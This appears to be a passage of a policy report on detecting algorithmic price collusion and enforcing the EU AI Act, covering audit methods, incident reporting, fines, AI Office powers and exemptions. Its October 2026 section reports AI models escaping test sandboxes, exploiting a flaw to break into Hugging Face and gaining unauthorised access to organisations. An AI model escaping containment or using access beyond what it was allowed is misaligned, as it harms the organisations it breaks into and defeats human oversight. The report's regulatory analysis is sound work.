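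*Collusion with Competitive Marginals* (Xu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) argues that regret audits of single sellers may fail to distinguish coordinated bidders in an auction from honest ones whose bids are noisy.

A seller could also fail the test by charging too little. Against a rival charging 0.66, seller 1 would have the same regret at 0.442 as at 0.60, because both prices are equally far from the most profitable price, 0.521. An authority could deal with this by acting only when the more profitable price is lower than the one the seller charged.

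Other researchers have tried to test for collusion without cost and demand data. In *Auditing Algorithmic Collusion from Strategy Graphs*, Eschenbaum and Meylahn (2026) let the auditor query a frozen copy of each seller's software, which no longer learns. The auditor finds what each copy would charge after every possible pair of previous prices, then draws a map with an arrow from each pair to the pair that would follow it.

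With three possible prices, the map has nine pairs of prices. In a competitive example, all nine lead straight to the low price. In a collusive one, a price cut leads first to a round in which both sellers charge the low price, then back to the high price. An auditor can see this detour in the shape of the map, even without knowing which prices are high.

Eschenbaum and Meylahn tested the method on 1,800 pairs of Q-learning programs with 15 prices each. Three measures of the map's shape had correlations between 0.57 and 0.67 in absolute value with the share of possible extra profit that the sellers captured. These measures are useful, but even the strongest accounts for less than half of the variation, too little to reach a verdict on a single company.

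The method also misses sellers that would respond to a price cut by keeping prices low permanently, since their map never leads back to the high price. In the three-price market, 27 of the 28 stable strategy pairs that looked competitive were of this kind. The objection from the Volkswagen case also applies, because the auditor has to trust that the frozen copy is the software the seller uses. The map grows quickly with the number of sellers: with 15 prices each, two sellers have 225 price combinations and four have more than 50,000.

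*Algorithmic Collusion is Algorithm Orchestration* (2025) describes a more specialised test. The auditor simulates Q-learning programs whose settings are best responses to each other, then checks statistically whether the observed prices follow the same distribution as the simulated ones. This could work if the auditor knew that both sellers used Q-learning and could simulate their market well, but few real investigations are likely to start with that much knowledge.

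An authority might prefer the input restriction discussed earlier, because checking a list of permitted inputs would be much easier than estimating regret. *Algorithmic collusion under asynchronous price updating* (2026) supports this approach. It finds that when sellers change prices at different times, collusive outcomes depend strongly on the information the algorithms use.

### What a regulator would have to require

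An auditor first needs a log of the probability with which the software chose each price. Ordinary sales records contain only prices and purchases, and the AI Act's logging duties do not cover most pricing software. Hartline and colleagues show that an auditor can sometimes estimate the probabilities from the prices alone if the software changes its behaviour slowly, but they do not yet have a test for whether it does.

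Language models are harder to test because an output such as "charge 0.60" doesn't show how likely the model was to choose a different price. The seller could add a small program that occasionally replaces the model's price with a random one and records the odds it used.

Sellers would also have to experiment on their customers. If the software had five prices to choose from and had to give each a probability of at least 1%, it would choose 5% of its prices at random. Hartline and colleagues prove that almost any good algorithm can run this way with limited harm to its performance. In the worst case, the experiments add 0.05 to the seller's regret when the maximum price is 1. That increase is small in some markets, but it is eight times the regret from collusion in the two-seller example. The actual increase would often be much smaller, particularly if the seller tried only sensible prices.

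The authority would need the power to demand cost records and audit every significant seller in the market. It would have to set the target regret separately for each market, since a regret of 0.006 per round may be a serious departure from competition in one and random noise in another. It would also need a law that lets it act on the result, because high regret does not prove an agreement between companies.

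A marketplace that offers its sellers a repricing tool is probably the best place to start. It already has the prices and sales of the tool's users, who are often numerous, and sellers typically enter their costs so that the tool does not sell at a loss. Hartline and colleagues suggest holding such sellers to the costs they report. A seller that overstated its cost alone would usually lose profit, because the tool would charge too much. Several sellers could still gain by overstating their costs together, so an auditor would have to check a sample of the reported costs against invoices.

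## Enforcement after a system is on the market

An authority that wanted to test pricing software for collusion would need a law that let it demand the records and act on the result. For high-risk systems, the AI Act lets authorities demand documents, test a system that is on sale, order corrections and impose fines. But the requirements they would enforce against the hiring tool don't apply until 2 December 2027, so the case below is invented and set in 2028.

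### One complaint, from signal to sanction

Suppose the vendor first sells its hiring tool in January 2028. Article 72 requires the vendor to collect and analyse data on how the tool performs for customers, following a monitoring plan in its technical documentation. The Commission will publish guidance with a voluntary template for these plans by 2 September 2027, three months before the rules start, and no longer has to impose a compulsory one. The European Union says this change lets each provider fit the monitoring to its own organisation, but authorities will find it harder to compare plans.

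By spring, the vendor's data show that the tool rarely shortlists women who have taken a career break. The vendor must report this if it is a "serious incident". The term covers deaths, serious harm to health, property or the environment, and serious disruption of critical infrastructure. It also covers breaches of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights, so unlawful discrimination can qualify.

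Springlex's *Article 73 Reporting of serious incidents* requires the vendor to report a serious incident to the authority in the country where it happened, as soon as the vendor finds that the tool caused it or is reasonably likely to have caused it. The vendor must normally report no later than 15 days after learning of the incident, or ten days for a death and two for a widespread infringement or a disruption of critical infrastructure. The authority then has seven days to take appropriate measures, according to the European Commission's *Article 73*.

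The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025) describes serious incident reports as an early warning system. That should work reasonably well for the MRI tool, because a doctor may notice a missed tumour. The hiring vendor sees only a statistical gap, and has to conclude that its own product probably broke the law before it has anything to report. In Burnat and Davidson's model, incident reports make vendors reduce risks because the reports give the regulator evidence that the vendor doesn't control, but a report written by the vendor hardly fits that description. The Act also requires deployers to tell the authority about serious incidents they identify, but a supermarket chain may not want to report its own discrimination.

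In this case the vendor reports nothing, and a rejected applicant complains. Anyone with grounds to suspect a breach can complain, according to the European Commission's *Market Surveillance Authorities under the AI Act*. The chain must tell applicants that it uses a high-risk system, so she knows about the software. Article 86 also entitles her to an explanation of the tool's role in a decision that significantly affects her. But the authority only has to take her complaint into account, and the Act gives her no right to a ruling on it.

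The authority then takes the following steps:

1. **It requests documents, data and logs.** It can see the technical documentation and the training and test data. It has to move quickly, because the vendor may delete logs after six months.
2. **It tests the tool.** It submits 600 pairs of CVs that are identical except for a one-year career break, and the CV with the break scores lower in 390 pairs. Chance alone would give about 300, with a standard deviation of about 12.
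3. **It asks for source code only if it has to.** It must need the code to judge whether the tool conforms, and its tests and checks of the documents must have proved insufficient. Here the test results are clear, so it probably has no right to the code.
4. **It orders a correction.** The vendor gets at most 15 working days to fix the tool, withdraw it from sale or recall it from customers.
5. **It restricts the tool if the vendor does nothing.** It can ban sales in its own country and must inform the Commission and the other member states. If nobody objects within three months, the other countries must restrict the tool too. If somebody does, the Commission decides.
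6. **It fines the vendor,** which can challenge the order and the fine in a national court.

The second step proves that career breaks lower the score, but not that the vendor broke the AI Act. The authority still has to show, for instance, that the vendor never examined its data for this bias. If the vendor followed a harmonised standard on bias, the authority also has to overcome the presumption of conformity.

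### Fines and smaller firms

Article 99 sets three maximum fines, each a fixed sum or a share of worldwide annual turnover. The maximum is the higher of the two amounts for large companies and the lower for small and medium-sized enterprises (SMEs). Except for fines over banned practices, the 2026 amendment extended the SME rule to "small mid-caps", companies slightly too big to be SMEs. The examples below are calculated from those rules.

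| Breach | Maximum | SME, €10 million turnover | Small mid-cap, €100 million | Large company, €2 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Banned practice | €35 million or 7% | €0.7 million | €35 million | €140 million |
| Most other duties, including those for high-risk systems | €15 million or 3% | €0.3 million | €3 million | €60 million |
| False or misleading information to authorities or notified bodies | €7.5 million or 1% | €0.1 million | €1 million | €20 million |

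For a small vendor, the maximum fine may be lower than the cost of complying. The Commission's 2021 estimates put the cost of setting up a quality management system and maintaining it for two years at about €336,000 or more. The maximum fine is €300,000, and the vendor might never have to pay it. An order to withdraw its only product would hurt the vendor much more, so corrective orders probably deter small firms more than fines do.

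The list of duties that carry the 3% fine does not include reporting serious incidents, so the penalty for a vendor that fails to report one depends mainly on national law. If the AI Office supervises the system, however, the amendment lets the office apply the 3% maximum to a breach of any applicable provision, including the reporting duty.

### National authorities and fundamental-rights bodies

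Market surveillance authorities supervise most AI systems, and each country decides how many to have. Cyprus has given the whole job to its Commissioner of Communications, while Ireland has divided it among 15 existing bodies, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu. The authority that already inspects a product normally supervises the AI in it too. The European Data Protection Supervisor covers the EU's own institutions.

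Article 77 lets equality bodies, data protection authorities and other bodies that protect fundamental rights get the evidence they need for their own work, but the AI Act does not let them order a vendor to change its tool. Originally, they could demand documentation directly under the Act, but only for high-risk uses listed in Annex III. They must now go through the market surveillance authority, which must obtain the material from the vendor if necessary. The amended article also covers information other than documents and is no longer limited to Annex III.

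If the documents are not enough to determine whether the hiring tool discriminates, an equality body can ask the market surveillance authority to organise a test. Under the new procedure, vendors do not have to answer several bodies separately, but an equality body may wait a long time if its country's market surveillance authority is slow or missing. The equality body can still use any powers it has under other laws to ask the company directly.

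### The AI Office's own field

The amendment gave the AI Office exclusive responsibility for systems built on a general-purpose model from the same company or corporate group, and for systems that are, or are part of, a very large online platform or search engine. The first group has exceptions for products, critical infrastructure, courts, and systems provided by police, border authorities or financial institutions.

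| System | Who supervises its provider |
|---|---|
| CV screener built on another company's model | National authority |
| CV screener sold by the company that made the model | AI Office |
| MRI tool sold by the company that made the model | National authority for medical devices |
| Chatbot built into a very large social network | AI Office |

National authorities still supervise a provider's customers, unless those customers belong to the provider's group. If a model developer sold its own CV screener to supermarkets across Europe, the AI Office would supervise the developer, and authorities in up to 27 countries would supervise the supermarkets. A national authority that suspects the developer of breaking the rules can ask the AI Office to act, and the office has four months to say whether it will.

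Under Article 75a, the office can demand information, order a company to give access to its systems and explain them, and make it preserve data. Its officials can enter business premises, copy records, question staff and seal rooms. Where national law requires a judge's permission, the judge may check that the inspection is neither arbitrary nor excessive, but not whether it is necessary. The power to enter covers only premises in the EU, so orders for remote access will matter more for a company whose engineers and servers are in California.

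The office can also appoint independent auditors, and it can recover its costs from a company that broke the rules. The company would neither choose the auditor nor negotiate the fee, which is close to the arrangement that worked in Gujarat. But the office decides case by case whether to use an auditor.

A case can end in a binding commitment under Article 75b. The company might promise to retrain its CV screener and have it retested every six months. The office can then close the case, and reopen it if the company breaks its promise, the facts change, or the information the company gave was misleading. Customers might get a better product sooner this way than after years in court. But because the office doesn't decide whether the company broke the law, rejected applicants get no finding to use in their own claims.

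Otherwise the office sends the company its preliminary findings, gives it access to the file and adopts a decision, with a fine if appropriate. The office must publish the main content of the decision. The Court of Justice of the European Union can review the fine and may cancel, reduce or increase it.

If a company refuses to cooperate or to obey a decision, the office can also impose periodic penalties of up to 5% of its "average daily income or worldwide annual turnover" for each day. Read literally, this wording could allow a penalty of €500 million a day for a company with a turnover of €10 billion. The sensible reading is 5% of one average day's turnover, or about €1.4 million a day for that company.

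### The record to December 2026

In March 2026, seven months after the deadline for naming authorities, only eight of the 27 member states appeared on the Commission's list of national contact points, according to Shadow AI Watch (2026). Three of those designations were still awaiting final adoption. By mid-June, nine countries had named all the authorities they needed. Brinsa (2026) reports in *Brussels Just Started Asking for Proof* that the list of 7 September still had no authority for several countries. All 27 have named their fundamental-rights bodies, though the number of bodies ranges from one in Hungary and Latvia to 20 in Belgium, Germany and Spain.

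These lists don't show whether an authority has staff who can test a hiring tool. They do show a possible problem with independence, because Hungary gave market surveillance to its Minister for Enterprise Development, who would have to penalise companies that the ministry is supposed to help grow. The consumer organisation BEUC had called for independent authorities two years earlier in *Need for independent national market surveillance authorities under the AI Act* (2024).

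The AI Office's capacity is also uncertain. In 2025 the Commission said the office had more than 125 staff, but they also work on research, innovation and policy. The amended Act requires "adequate resources" for enforcement but leaves the amount to the EU's budget procedure.

The Commission's powers to enforce the rules on general-purpose models took effect on 2 August 2026, and it first used them later that month. It asked some developers of the most advanced models how they protect those models from theft, how much access they give to external evaluators and how they monitor use. It also asked more than 30 companies about copyright, as Euractiv reported on 26 August in *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*.

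In October the Commission took up two incidents from the summer. *EU Readies First AI Act Cases Against OpenAI and Anthropic* (Faisal, 2026) describes how OpenAI's models escaped their test environment during security tests in July and used a previously unknown flaw to break into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. A model from Anthropic also reached the internet during testing and gained unauthorised access to three organisations. Both companies had voluntarily handed over documents, but the AI Office found the documents insufficient and sent formal requests, according to a Euronews report cited in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026).

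*EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) cites a Bloomberg report that formal investigations of the two companies could open in December or January. As of 6 December, the Commission had opened no formal proceedings against either company; a spokesperson said it had so far only sent requests and was assessing the replies. No authority appears to have announced a fine under the Act. If the Commission finds a breach, it can fine a model provider up to €15 million or 3% of turnover, whichever is higher.

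The companies have a serious legal defence. The Act exempts research, testing and development done before a model goes on the market, and lawyers quoted in October argued that the exemption covers both incidents. But Article 55 requires providers of the most capable models to assess and reduce systemic risks from developing them, as well as from selling them. That duty would mean little if it never covered a dangerous test. The exemption may also not protect a company if the model involved was already on sale. The Commission's reading seems at least arguable, but only a court can settle the question.

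### Systems that authorities may never see

A vendor that wrongly decides its product is not on the Annex III list doesn't register it, so authorities have to find the product some other way. New York's experience with bias audits suggests that authorities will miss many such products unless they look for them. An authority could start by searching vendors' advertising for phrases such as "AI candidate ranking" and asking vendors that have not registered their products to explain why.

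Some deployers will also give authorities useful information. Public bodies, and companies that use AI for credit scoring or life insurance, must assess the effect on fundamental rights before they start using a system and notify the authority of the results. A supermarket chain will not have to do this for its hiring tool. According to Uuk, the Commission is collecting comments on a template for these assessments until 15 January 2027.

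### Old systems that stay exempt

Article 111 creates a larger gap. It exempts systems already on sale when the rules start from "this Regulation", apart from the bans in Article 5, until their design changes significantly. If the vendor had lawfully sold one copy of its tool in November 2027 instead of January 2028, the applicant's complaint would probably have failed. Read literally, the exemption would free the vendor from monitoring the tool and reporting incidents as well as from the conformity assessment, and the authority would have no basis in the Act's high-risk rules for ordering a correction.

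It may also be hard to tell when the exemption ends. A recital in the original Act equates a significant change with a "substantial modification", which depends partly on whether the provider planned the change in its initial conformity assessment. An exempt tool never had that assessment, so if the vendor retrains its model every month, an authority has no approved plan to compare the new version with and may have no documentation of the old one.

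The vendor would therefore have reason to launch before the deadline, describe every later update as minor, and put off improvements. A redesign that removed the penalty for career breaks could bring the whole tool under the Act, but the tool would stay exempt if the vendor left this fault in place. Large customers could limit the damage by refusing to buy tools that do not meet the new requirements, but the applicants do not have that bargaining power.

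### Uneven capacity and overlapping regulators

Any EU country where the tool is on sale can investigate, even if the authority in the vendor's own country is weak, and its restrictions can spread to the rest of the EU. A few well-staffed authorities could therefore handle much of the enforcement for the whole EU. They would still depend on evidence from other countries, and an applicant in a country with no authority has no obvious place to complain. The Commission can go through the slow process of taking a government to court for failing to name one.

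Too many regulators can also be a problem. CMS's *There are around 2,000 AI market surveillance authorities in the EU* warns that this decentralised system could lead to fragmented regulation. The law firm's figure is consistent with the missing designations if it includes the many bodies that already inspect ordinary products. A market surveillance authority, a data protection authority and an equality body could all examine the same faulty hiring tool. The first would check whether the tool complies with the AI Act, the second whether the company used personal data lawfully, and the third whether anyone suffered discrimination.

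The amendment requires these bodies to cooperate and the AI Office to take account of fines that other regulators have imposed for the same conduct. It is less clear how freely they can share evidence. Article 75a restricts information the AI Office collects under it to the purposes of the AI Act, while Article 77 gives equality bodies access to information they need under other laws. If the AI Office obtained a vendor's bias tests, the vendor could argue that an equality body may not use them in a discrimination case.

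### What someone harmed by a system can claim

Even if the authority wins its case against the hiring vendor, the woman who complained gets neither an interview nor compensation. The fine goes to the state, and she has to bring her own claim under other laws.

In 2022, the Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive that would have made this easier. A court could have ordered the vendor to disclose evidence about a high-risk system. In some cases, it could also have presumed that the vendor's breach of a duty caused the tool's harmful output. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement.

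A separate law, the revised Product Liability Directive, covers products sold after 9 December 2026 and explicitly includes software. A patient injured because the MRI tool missed a tumour can claim compensation without proving that the maker was careless. If the technology makes it excessively difficult to prove the defect or its effect, the court can presume whichever is too difficult to prove. The directive covers death, injury, and damage to property or data, but not discrimination or a lost job opportunity, so it does not help the applicant.

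Her best claim is against the supermarket chain, under EU equality law. If she can show facts that suggest discrimination, the chain has to prove there was none. Those facts are hard to get. In *Meister*, a 2012 case about a rejected software engineer, the Court of Justice ruled that an applicant had no right to learn whether the employer had hired someone else. But a court could treat the employer's complete refusal to give information as one sign of discrimination.

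The authority's test of 600 pairs of CVs would be much better evidence than most applicants could obtain alone. This makes public enforcement more important now that the liability proposal has been withdrawn. Consumer groups can bring collective claims over breaches of the AI Act, which could help people whom a lender's software wrongly rejected, but not job applicants, because they are not consumers in this sense.

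### Was the postponement justified?

The case for postponing the high-risk rules is mainly practical. If the rules had started in August 2026, vendors would have had no harmonised standard to follow, and several countries would have had no authority to enforce them. Careful vendors would have paid to interpret vague requirements themselves and might have had to redo the work later, while careless ones would have faced little risk. Supporters can also point out that the same amendment strengthened enforcement by giving the AI Office its powers over systems.

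In November 2025, before the Commission published its proposal, more than 120 civil-society organisations and trade unions called the wider package of changes to EU digital law a historic rollback of digital rights. One of their concerns was delay. For example, a tool that screens two million applicants a year would screen another 2.7 million during the extra 16 months, without any duty under the Act to test it for bias first. Postponement also rewards the governments and committees that missed their deadlines, while people who had no part in the delay wait longer for protection.

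The groups' opposition may have had some effect on the simplification measures. The Commission wanted to abolish registration for systems that claim the low-risk exemption, which would have hidden them from authorities and the public, but legislators kept the requirement. Other organisations have since focused on the rules already in force. The open letter that Stuart Russell backed also asked EU leaders to follow up the questions to AI companies with model evaluations, fines and removal from the market if necessary.

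The missing standards are a good reason to start enforcement later, since a requirement is hard to enforce before anyone has turned it into a usable test, but not to exempt older systems indefinitely. A vendor that could not have known how to test for bias in 2026 should be able to find out by 2030, when systems meant for public authorities must comply regardless of when they went on sale. Legislators could have set the same deadline for the hiring tool that the supermarket chain uses.
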